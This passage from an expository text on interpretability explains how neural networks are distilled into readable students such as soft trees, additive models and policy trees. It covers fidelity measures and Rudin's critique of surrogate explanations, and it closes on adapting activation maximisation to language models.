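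The branches are probabilities, so gradients can pass through the whole tree. Frosst and Hinton therefore fix the tree's size in advance and train all its filters and leaves together. The loss compares each leaf's probabilities with the target and gives more weight to leaves that the input is likely to reach. Early in training, some nodes tended to send nearly all inputs down one branch and then stop improving. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton penalise unequal use of the two branches. The penalty is weaker at deeper nodes, where an uneven split may be right.

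They tested the method on handwritten digits with a tree of depth 8:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network (the teacher) | 99.21% |
| Soft tree trained on the true labels | 94.45% |
| Soft tree trained with the teacher's soft targets | 96.76% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that it was between 96.0% and 97.6%. They also mixed the true labels into the training targets, which makes the tree a weaker explanation of the teacher. On a harder task, recognising printed letters from numerical measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78% to 81%. The teachers for this task were 95.9% accurate, so the tree must have disagreed with them on at least 15% of the test examples.

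A filter's weights are easy to display as an image, which shows the filter's preferred pattern without activation maximisation. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter picks out the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The researchers also learned something about Connect Four from a tree trained on the game, whose first filter separated positions with pieces near the edges from those with pieces in the centre.

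To explain one classification by a depth-8 tree, a reader follows the most probable path and looks at eight filters. To understand the whole model, the reader would have to study 255 filters, each with 784 weights for a digit image. The tree is therefore much better for explaining single decisions than as a global explanation.

### Additive students

An additive student gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit the form

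$$\hat F(x)=h_0+h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)+\dots+h_p(x_p)$$

where $h_0$ is a constant and each $h_i$ is a curve that can take almost any shape. They build the curves from splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials) or from many small trees that each use one variable. Training minimises the average squared difference between $\hat F$ and the teacher's output, which is a logit if the teacher is a classifier.

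Each curve shows the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the output on the vertical axis. A flat stretch means that changes within that range do not affect the student's output, and a jump marks a threshold. The difference in height between two points is the change in the output when only that variable moves from one value to the other.

The reading is exact for the student but only approximate for a network in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In the loan example, the best additive student of the refusal logit minus the granting logit for ordinary applicants has an income curve that falls by 1.25 between 20,000 and 40,000. In the network, the same rise in income leaves this difference unchanged for anyone who owes less than 10,000 and lowers it by 2 for anyone who owes more than 20,000. The student's curve averages these effects. The student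 still reaches the same decision as the network for about 98% of ordinary applicants, so high agreement on decisions does not guarantee that a curve is right for any particular group.

Adding a term for a pair of variables, $h_{12}(x_1,x_2)$, would fix this, but the term would need a two-dimensional plot. There is no simple way to draw a term with more than two variables.

Tan and colleagues checked the curves by changing the teacher in known ways. They added 1 to the outcome in a bicycle-hire dataset whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. The student's humidity curve gained a bump about 1 high over that range. In another test, they trained a network on medical measurements that doctors had sorted into bands, but gave the student the original measurements. The student's curves had steps at the edges of the bands, which it could have learned only from the network's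 answers.

Tan and colleagues also used the curves to audit a credit network. For 16 variables, the organisers of a competition wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as the variable increased. The student's curves went the right way for 15 of them, but the curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account went the wrong way. Tan and colleagues then varied this input in the network itself, and the predictions moved in the wrong direction for 70% of the records, so the curve had revealed a real fault in the network.

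Fidelity varied a lot between tasks. In the bicycle-hire data, the student typically differed from the network by 0.92, while the network typically differed from the true outcomes by 0.38. The variables in that data probably interact too strongly for separate curves to be adequate.

### Comparing a score with real outcomes

A student's curves describe the teacher but don't show whether its behaviour is justified. To investigate this, Distill-and-Compare, by Tan and colleagues, trains two additive models on the same people and variables. One is a student of the risk score, and the other predicts the actual outcome, such as whether a person reoffended. The auditor subtracts one model's curve from the other's for each variable and looks for differences too large to be chance.

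The two models being compared must have the same form. Additive models work well because each curve in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Two trees may have different tests in different places, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from the other. The score and the outcomes must also be on the same scale, so the researchers first transformed scores that did not rise steadily with the observed risk.

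For COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the two models agreed on the effect of previous offences. They disagreed in other places:

- The score's student gave people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, but the outcome model gave them the highest.
- The student rated African Americans as a higher risk, and white people as a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
- It also rated women as a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and men as a lower one.

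These results suggest what to investigate, but they don't establish how COMPAS works. The student reproduced the score poorly, only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, and the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination.

The audit checks for missing variables by comparing the two models' errors. If the data lack something that both affects the score and predicts the outcome, both models tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other scores. Random forests, which can represent interactions, did not imitate COMPAS any better, and adding 3,000 people to the student's data hardly helped. These results suggest missing variables rather than a badly chosen student.

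Comparison can also reveal information that a score does not use. The Chicago police score left out eight of the recorded variables, as its student had correctly shown. The outcome model gave those variables weight, so they had predictive value.

### Trees for control policies

Some networks choose a series of actions, and a student of such a network faces an extra difficulty. One wrong action can lead to a situation that the teacher would never have got into, so the student has no examples of what to do next. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this in five steps:

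1. Run the teacher and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the teacher would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the others and train a new tree, favouring situations where a wrong action is costly.
5. Repeat the last two steps several times and keep the tree that performs best in simulation.

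VIPER measures the possible loss from a bad action in a situation $s$ as $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. $V(s)$ is the teacher's estimate of total future reward, and $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate if action $a$ is taken first. If two actions would lead to rewards of 10 and 9.9, the loss is 0.1. If they would lead to 10 and 0, the loss is 10, and the situation is 100 times as likely to enter the training sample. A small tree can then make its errors where the choice of action hardly matters.

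VIPER was designed as much for verification as for reading. A tree consists of simple tests, so a program can check properties that would be very difficult to prove for a network. The researchers extracted a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong and proved that the tree never loses.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network into a decision tree. The network relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment connects to the grid. It has two layers of 256 units and chooses among 219 possible actions. For training data, they used only the network's own runs and kept only situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree used all 100 leaves it was allowed and reached a depth of 18, with 199 nodes in total.

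The tree chose the teacher's top action in 78.3% of test situations, and one of its top three in 99.9%. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher did worse because it was not fully trained and chose partly at random, which sometimes led to poor actions, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. In one simulation, however, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

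The tree is less successful as an explanation of the network. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If the test situations are similar, a student that always gave that action would match the teacher in at least 68% of them, so the other 99 leaves add at most about 10 percentage points of agreement.

The tree also relies on different information from the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs and found that the teacher depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mostly on which equipment was connected where. An engineer who read the tree to find out which inputs the teacher uses most would come to the wrong conclusion. This does not matter if the tree replaces the teacher, because the engineer then needs to understand only the tree.

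### How large a tree can people read?

Dmitruka and Freivalds consider their tree small enough to inspect directly, but they did not test this with grid operators. How readable the tree is depends on the task. An operator can check one decision by following a single path of at most 18 tests, though this is tedious. Finding every situation in which the controller takes a certain action is harder, because the operator has to find all the leaves with that action and combine the conditions on each path. With 100 leaves, few people could do this reliably without help.

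The best evidence from human readers concerns a much smaller tree. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node diabetes tree and a shorter list of rules, both imitating the same forest. The students answered questions about the tree more accurately, so the form of an explanation can matter more than its length. When they had to work out which parts of the explanation applied to a particular group of patients, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. A rule in such a list applies only if all the earlier rules fail, so the reader has to remember what each of them excluded.

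The study shows that people with technical training can use a tree of 31 nodes. It does not show how large a tree can get before people can't understand it, because the participants saw only one size of tree for this task. The power-grid tree has more than six times as many nodes.

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) reports that trees and other students that model interactions tended to match the teacher more closely than additive students, but that machine learning practitioners in a user study made better use of the additive explanations. The practitioners found large trees overwhelming and distrusted linear models, which seemed too simple. Additive students also get harder to read as variables are added, because each variable has its own plot. A student for a pneumonia dataset with 46 variables has 46 curves.

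Software can help with a tree that is too large to read. *REASONX*, by State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), converts each path of a tree into a set of inequalities. The user can then fix some inputs, leave others open and get the ranges that lead to each answer. For the loan tree, a query that fixes the income at 25,000 would return "grant" for debts up to 17,500. However, the user has to know what to look for. The diabetes researchers noticed the strange role of nail infections because they could see the whole tree.

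### Choosing a form and a size

The form should suit the data and the kind of effect the reader needs to see:

| Student | Best for showing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with tests on single variables | Rules for particular subgroups | Needs many steps to follow a gradual or diagonal boundary |
| Tree with m-of-n tests | Cases where several weak signs count together | Each test takes longer to read |
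| Soft tree | Patterns across an image or a board | Too many filters to study if the tree is deep |
| Additive model | The effect of each variable over its whole range | Averages out interactions |

To choose a size, train students of several sizes and plot their fidelity on held-out inputs against their complexity. TREPAN's order of growth makes this easy because one run produces a tree of every size up to the limit. For the loan network's ordinary applicants, trees that divide incomes into equal bands and set one debt threshold for each band give these results:

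| Income bands | Tests in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 98.4% |
| 8 | 15 | 99.2% |
| 16 | 31 | 99.6% |

Each doubling of the bands halves the disagreements but roughly doubles the number of tests to read. Going from one test to three reduces disagreement by 3.1 percentage points, while going from 15 to 31 reduces it by only 0.4. A reader who wants the general pattern could stop at three or seven tests. The right number also depends on which applicants the tree still gets wrong, since even a few errors may matter if they all affect the same group.

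The measure of complexity should reflect how hard a student is to read. Counting nodes favours m-of-n trees, so counting conditions is fairer, and for additive students it is natural to count curves. None of these counts can replace a trial with the intended readers. One can give them students of several sizes, have them predict each student's answers to new cases, and note the size at which their predictions start to get worse. Choosing a size by its fidelity on held-out inputs slightly overestimates that fidelity, so the final figure should come from inputs that were not used in the choice.

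A curve that rises slowly may mean that the form is wrong. The loan trees need more and more tests because they approximate a diagonal boundary with steps, while a single test on debt minus half the income gives 100% fidelity. If no readable form comes close enough, the auditor can measure fidelity at each leaf of a tree, as State and colleagues do, and rely only on the rules that match the network well.

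## Measuring how far the student agrees with the network

A single fidelity figure can make a useless student look good. Suppose a lender's network approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 100. A student that approves everybody agrees with the network on 900 of them, so its fidelity is 90%. But it doesn't show which applicants the network refuses or why.

### Agreement beyond chance

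For students that choose between answers, fidelity has so far meant the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which they match the network. Here is how a decision tree might do on the same 1,000 applicants:

| | Network approves | Network refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree approves | 870 | 40 | 910 |
| Tree refuses | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tree agrees with the network on 930 applicants, so its fidelity is 93%, only three points higher than that of the student that approves everybody. But the tree has clearly learned something, since it finds 60 of the network's 100 refusals, which makes its fidelity on those applicants 60%. The overall figure also doesn't show how weak the tree still is on refusals. It misses the other 40, and the network approves a third of the applicants that the tree refuses.

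Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the student gave out the same numbers of approvals and refusals at random. For the tree, both models would approve by chance in $0.9\times0.91=81.9\%$ of cases and both would refuse in $0.1\times0.09=0.9\%$, so $p_e$ is 0.828. Kappa is then $(0.93-0.828)/(1-0.828)=0.59$, so the tree achieves 59% of the possible improvement over chance. For the student that approves everybody, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9, so kappa is zero.

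Kappa does not replace the full table. A second tree that matches all 100 refusals but only 830 approvals also has a fidelity of 93%, and its kappa is 0.70. The network would approve 70 of the 170 applicants this tree refuses. Whether this tree is better than the first depends on which mistake matters more to the reader. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If a network and its student each refused half of the applicants, 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86.

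Two models that are both usually right will often agree for that reason alone, and neither figure accounts for this. Measuring that agreement requires a control like the one Stanton and colleagues used, a student trained on a different teacher.

The agreement rate also ignores how confident the models are. The small loan network from the beginning gave its first applicant a 73% probability of refusal. A student that gives 60% and another that gives 99% both agree with the network's decision. *ExplainReduce* (2025) compares the probabilities themselves, using the squared Hellinger distance:

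$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' probabilities for answer $i$. The distance from the network is 0.010 for the first student and 0.098 for the second. *ExplainReduce* calls the average of this distance "fidelity", so there a lower fidelity is better. Readers who compare figures from different papers need to check which convention each one uses.

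### R-squared and the linearity score

If the network outputs a number, such as a price or a risk score, the usual measure is $R^2$ against the network's outputs:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i\,(f(x_i)-\bar f)^2}$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the student and $\bar f$ is the network's average output. A student that does worse than always giving this average scores below 0.

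Suppose the network gives five applicants risk scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the student is off by 4 points each time. The squared errors add up to 80, and the squared distances of the network's scores from their average add up to 1,000, so $R^2$ is $1 - 80/1000 = 0.92$. If the network's scores were 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, the same errors would give an $R^2$ of $-7$. $R^2$ compares the errors with the spread of the network's outputs, so a report should also give the typical error in points.

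Some papers instead report the squared correlation, $r^2$, which ignores differences in scale. A student that doubled each of the first five scores would have a perfect $r^2$ of 1, but its $R^2$ would be $-4.5$.

Eshbaugh defines the linearity score $\lambda(f)$ as the $R^2$ of the best linear student. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce the network's outputs almost exactly. To check the score, he trained a network on noisy samples of $x\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-4$ and 4. The network fitted the data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its linearity score was $-0.01$. A readable student is still possible, because the network has only one input and an additive student could show its behaviour as a single curve.

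A high linearity score can be misleading too. In the medical insurance example, the score was 0.92, yet the linear student predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on those costs.

The nonlinear behaviour that the student left out can't be the reason, because the other model was linear too. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of person, and data were unlimited, the two linear models would be identical, because random variation in individual costs would average out. The network's overall trend may have been slightly wrong, and the student may have reproduced the error. Differences between the training and test data could also contribute.

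### Fidelity for each group

A tree can have high overall fidelity but low fidelity for some groups of applicants. Suppose 800 of the lender's applicants are employees and 200 are self-employed. If the tree agrees with the network on 768 employees and 162 self-employed people, its fidelity is 93% overall, but 96% for employees and 81% for the self-employed. The tree is nearly five times as likely to disagree with the network about a self-employed applicant as about an employee.

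Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on four datasets about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They trained each network on half of the data and its students on another 30%, then tested both on the remaining records. The global students were additive models and small decision trees. For each student, they subtracted the fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity from the overall fidelity. This gap would be 12 percentage points for the lender's tree.

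The gaps were largest in the law student data, where the network predicted who would pass the bar exam and the groups were five racial categories. For the group with the lowest fidelity, the additive student was 13.5 points below average and the tree was 11.5 points below. In the other three datasets, which had only two groups each, no student of a neural network had a gap above 1.2 points. Overall fidelity does not show where large gaps occur. An auditor also cannot identify the group with the lowest fidelity from group size, because it was not always the smallest group.

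Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by repeating records from smaller groups until all groups were equally common in the tree's training data, but this didn't help consistently. They also retrained the law-school network so that its predictions differed less between racial groups. The average difference between groups in the tree's agreement rate then fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the difference rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points when they measured whether the tree ranked people in the same order as the network.

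A student with high overall fidelity can also make an unfair network look fair.

An auditor can group the inputs by demographic, by the leaves of a tree, by ranges of an important variable or by the network's confidence. Even small groups need enough test cases, though. If a student agrees with the network on 18 of 20 people, its true fidelity for that group could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

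### Inputs unlike the training data

A student can match a network perfectly on ordinary inputs but often disagree with it on others. The small loan network's ordinary applicants earn between 20,000 and 40,000, and the rule "refuse if the debt exceeds 5,000 plus half the income" has 100% fidelity for them. If the lender starts to receive applications spread evenly over incomes of 60,000 to 80,000 and debts of 40,000 to 60,000, the rule agrees with the network on only 34% of them.

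The rule fails because unit $B$, which raises the logit for granting the loan, is zero for every income up to 40,000. Ordinary applicants could not have revealed this, however many were used, because $B$ has no effect on the network's answers for them.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of failure in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes next, using 200,000 strings of brackets with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To do this, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back in the string.

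A transformer finds earlier items through attention. It computes a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, and compares it with similar lists for earlier positions, called keys. In these networks, each list had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings.
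- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several.

They then compared the simplified networks with the originals on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, strings with new patterns, and strings with deeper nesting. The original networks were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

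A simplified network with only four directions made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns it often differed, although the original still got almost all of them right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the network could not handle new patterns. A version with eight directions failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

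The third simplification led to the opposite mistake, making the network look more capable than it was. It matched the original network well on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplification that matches the network on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another.

The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer differences between depths. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar strings. The loan rule was somewhat similar, since it captured everything that mattered for ordinary applicants.

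Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the transformers on Java functions and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest when they simplified one attention component that helps to repeat words from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

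These networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time instead of training a separate student. The results are still relevant to distillation because a student also learns from a particular set of inputs what to keep and what to discard. Adding unfamiliar inputs to that set may help, but only if the auditor knows which kinds to add.

A later test by Eshbaugh did use separate students. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then a linear student to imitate it. He tested both on the middle range and on the two ends he had left out:

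| Incomes | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's typical error | Student's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity fell by more than half at the low end, which Eshbaugh attributes to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour there. A narrower spread in the network's predictions could also have caused part of the fall, since it lowers $R^2$ even when the errors stay the same.

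At the high end, fidelity held steady while the network became much less accurate, and the student predicted the prices better than the network did. Steady fidelity therefore doesn't show that the network still works. An auditor who expects the inputs to change needs to measure both fidelity and accuracy on the new inputs.

### The same answers for different reasons

Even on ordinary inputs, a student can match the network while using different variables, as the bail rules did. Suppose a lender records whether each of 1,000 applicants has missed a payment and whether they have an overdraft. The two usually go together: 480 applicants have both, 480 have neither, 20 have only a missed payment and 20 have only an overdraft. The network refuses everyone who has missed a payment and ignores overdrafts. Four possible students do as follows:

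| Student refuses applicants with | Fidelity on all 1,000 | Fidelity on the 40 with only one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 50% |
| Either | 98% | 50% |
| An overdraft | 96% | 0% |

The second and third students are equally faithful, but they have conflicting implications for an applicant with both problems. Paying off the overdraft would be enough to get a loan under the second student but not under the third. The fourth student doesn't use missed payments, the only feature the network uses, yet its fidelity is still 96%.

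The last column shows how to tell the students apart. When two inputs usually agree, only the cases where they differ can show which one the network uses. If there are too few such cases, an auditor who can query the network can create more by changing one input and leaving the other alone. In this example, removing the overdraft never changes the network's answer. However, the altered records may be unusual, and the network may treat very unusual records differently from ordinary ones.

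Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many different models perform similarly well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two such models can have different explanations for the same prediction. The term usually refers to models that predict the truth equally well, but the four students show that it also applies to models that imitate a network equally well.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far language models agree on their answers and on their reasons. They gave eleven models thousands of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences.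 On these questions, every pair agreed more on the answers than on which sentences mattered.

Two models that both answer correctly will have correlated outputs even if they have little else in common, and this accounted for some of the agreement on answers. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 over those whose true answer was "yes" and 0.35 over those whose true answer was "no". Comparing models within each true answer narrowed the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons, and the gap could reverse when both models were right.

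None of the eleven models was trained to imitate another, so a distilled student might share more of its teacher's reasons. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives some support for this. It compared a network that classifies graphs, which are sets of linked items, with a surrogate, and the two agreed substantially on which parts of each graph mattered. But the surrogate was a network of the same kind as the original. A decision tree or a set of curves has a very different form, so there is less reason to expect the same result.

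### Trees that change from run to run

If several students are about equally faithful, chance may decide which one the auditor sees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) demonstrated this in *Approximation Trees*, using one random forest (a group of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) as a fixed teacher. They extracted a five-level tree from it 100 times, drawing new artificial inputs each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs whether the limit at each node was 10,000, 100,000 or a million artificial inputs, but all 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million.

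Trees with different structures can have the same fidelity because two tests may separate the network's answers almost equally well. Random variation in the inputs then determines which test the program picks. Every test further down depends on that choice, so a small difference near the top can produce an entirely different tree.

Zhou and colleagues propose drawing more inputs until the choice becomes reliable. At each node, their program compares the best test with its rivals and estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would favour a different one. If $p$ is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, the program increases the sample from $n$ to

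$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $z_p$ is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a probability of $p$. For example, if 10,000 inputs give $p=0.3$ and the limit is 0.1, then $z_p$ is 0.52 and $z_\alpha$ is 1.28, so the program needs about 60,000 inputs. If two tests are almost exactly as good as each other, it may need so many that it has to stop at a fixed maximum.

The student tree varied between runs on data from a questionnaire for diagnosing depression, which covered 836 patients and 88 questions. The teacher was again a random forest. Even with up to 500,000 artificial inputs at each split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. It needed at most five questions and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time.

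Whether instability matters depends on what the tree is for. A clinic that replaces the forest with one of these trees can use that tree to explain its diagnoses, regardless of how the tree was produced, but someone who wants to learn about the forest should distrust any detail that disappears when the program runs again. An auditor can check for such details with little effort by extracting ten or twenty trees and noting which tests keep appearing.

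A repeatable tree can still be wrong. If overdrafts gave slightly better splits than any other available variable, the program would choose them every time, even if the network used missed payments that the auditor had not recorded. Also, Zhou and colleagues stabilised the tree for one particular forest, and a forest trained on a different sample of patients might produce a different tree.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

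Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such problems are a reason to give up surrogate explanations for decisions in areas such as bail, parole or medical treatment. If a student matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network, so a student used to explain a network must be wrong about it somewhere. A student that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if people can't tell when it is wrong, they cannot trust the student or, in turn, the network.

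Rudin considers it more serious that a student may use different variables from the network. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS reoffending score and, because their model gave weight to race, concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through variables that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history. A linear model that cannot represent the true effect of age may use race to partly compensate. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

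A student also adds a second model that can go wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, which people enter from a survey. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake. A student that imitates the score doesn't prevent these mistakes, whereas a model with three inputs gives people fewer chances to make them.

Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start. She argues that readable models are usually not much less accurate than others when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table. For predicting reoffending, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS. In her own work on failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms varied in accuracy by no more than 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions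 considerably.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that if many models are almost equally accurate, one of them may well be readable, and developers can choose it. They would then not need a student, so the Rashomon effect can be useful even though it makes any one student hard to trust. An accurate, readable model is not guaranteed to exist for every task, and is much more plausible for loan records than for photographs.

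### Exact copies

A surrogate can sometimes match the original model exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. This is possible because each tree in the forest compares variables with fixed thresholds. The thresholds divide the inputs into boxes, and the forest's answer is the same everywhere within a box. For example, three thresholds for income and four for debt give $4\times5=20$ boxes.

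The algorithm then looks for the smallest tree that gives every box the right answer. If all the boxes in a region have the same answer, a single leaf is enough. Otherwise, it tries splitting the region at each threshold, finds the best tree for each part and keeps the split that gives the shallowest tree. It stores the best tree for each region so that it never solves the same region twice.

Ten variables with nine thresholds each give ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree and checking that a given tree is exact are both NP-hard. Their algorithm often works in practice because it avoids examining most regions. They tested it on six datasets with forests of ten small trees. On the slowest dataset, finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds on average, and finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes.

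A tree that matches a forest exactly can be hard to read. The trees with the fewest leaves had 227 on average, ranging from 12 to 890 across datasets, while the original forests had about 51 leaves in total. Many branches covered combinations that never occurred in the training data, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man. Removing these branches reduced the shallowest trees from an average of 567 leaves to 33 with almost no change in accuracy, but the smaller trees were no longer guaranteed to match the forest everywhere.

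Rudin could fairly reply that an exact and readable tree supports her case, because the lender could use the tree instead. Still, the conversion shows that an opaque model can sometimes lead to a readable one without loss.

Vidal and colleagues say that neural networks usually can't be converted exactly because they are highly nonlinear. The small loan network is an exception. It has only two units, and the output of each is either zero or follows a straight line, so two debt limits, one for incomes up to 40,000 and one for higher incomes, reproduce every decision.

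The number of possible on-and-off patterns doubles with every unit. A network with 512 units, as many as the power-grid controller has in its two layers, could have up to about $10^{154}$ patterns. Most of these may never occur, but even a tiny fraction of them would produce too many rules to read.

### Approximate knowledge and outside audits

An approximate student can still be useful if people know how large its errors are and where they occur. An auditor who can run the network can check the student's answer for any particular applicant against the network's. Rudin's assumption that people cannot tell which tenth of the student's answers is wrong therefore does not hold for such an auditor. The auditor can also estimate each rule's error rate. If a rule matches the network on all of 300 randomly chosen test cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of similar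 cases.

This addresses the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about wrong reasons. In the overdraft example, the rule "refuse applicants with an overdraft" gives the right answer for 480 of the 500 people it refuses, but the wrong reason for all of them. To cover reasons too, an error rate for answers would need to be reported with tests that change one input at a time. An auditor who has only a list of past decisions and cannot query the network can't run such tests, and in that case Rudin's term "summary of predictions" is more accurate.

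Outside auditors often cannot choose which model to study. A defendant, a journalist or a regulator cannot replace COMPAS with three rules, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Advice to build a readable model does not help them find out what the existing one does. Tan and colleagues designed their audits for this situation, using recorded scores and outcomes without querying the model.

Rudin recognises that companies have a financial reason to keep their models opaque, since few customers would pay for three rules that anyone can apply, and she sees policy as the only remedy. Until a law or a buyer requires a readable model, an imperfect student may be the best evidence available to people outside the company. The COMPAS audit shows how limited that evidence can be, because the data probably lacked variables that the score used. A lender that builds its own model from ordinary loan records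 does not face these limits. It should try a readable model first, and use a network with a student only if the network performs well enough to justify the extra uncertainty.

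## Using both methods on language models

A language model is a network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. Both methods need changes to work on language models. Activation maximisation relies on gradient ascent, which can't move gradually from one token to another, and distillation can't produce a readable student that reproduces everything a language model does.

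### Why the basic search fails on text

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The later layers accept any list of numbers, so gradient ascent can adjust the embeddings to maximise a unit's activation. But the resulting embeddings usually lie between those of real tokens and don't correspond to any text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that moving each one to the nearest real token can leave the unit with a low activation.

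Suppose an embedding is a single number $x$, with "red" at 0, "blue" at 0.5 and "green" at 4, and a unit's activation is $x(4-x)$. Gradient ascent ends at $x=2$, where the activation is 4, but no token has that embedding. The nearest token is "blue", with an activation of 1.75.

The gradient can still help to choose between real tokens. At "red" it is 4, so it predicts that switching to "blue" would add $4\times0.5=2$ and switching to "green" would add $4\times4=16$. The true changes are 1.75 and 0. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from research on attacks against language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the network on a sample of them and keeps the best.

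The prompts that maximise an activation are usually gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens, and hardly any of them are sensible text.

### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for text that a language model would consider improbable:

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

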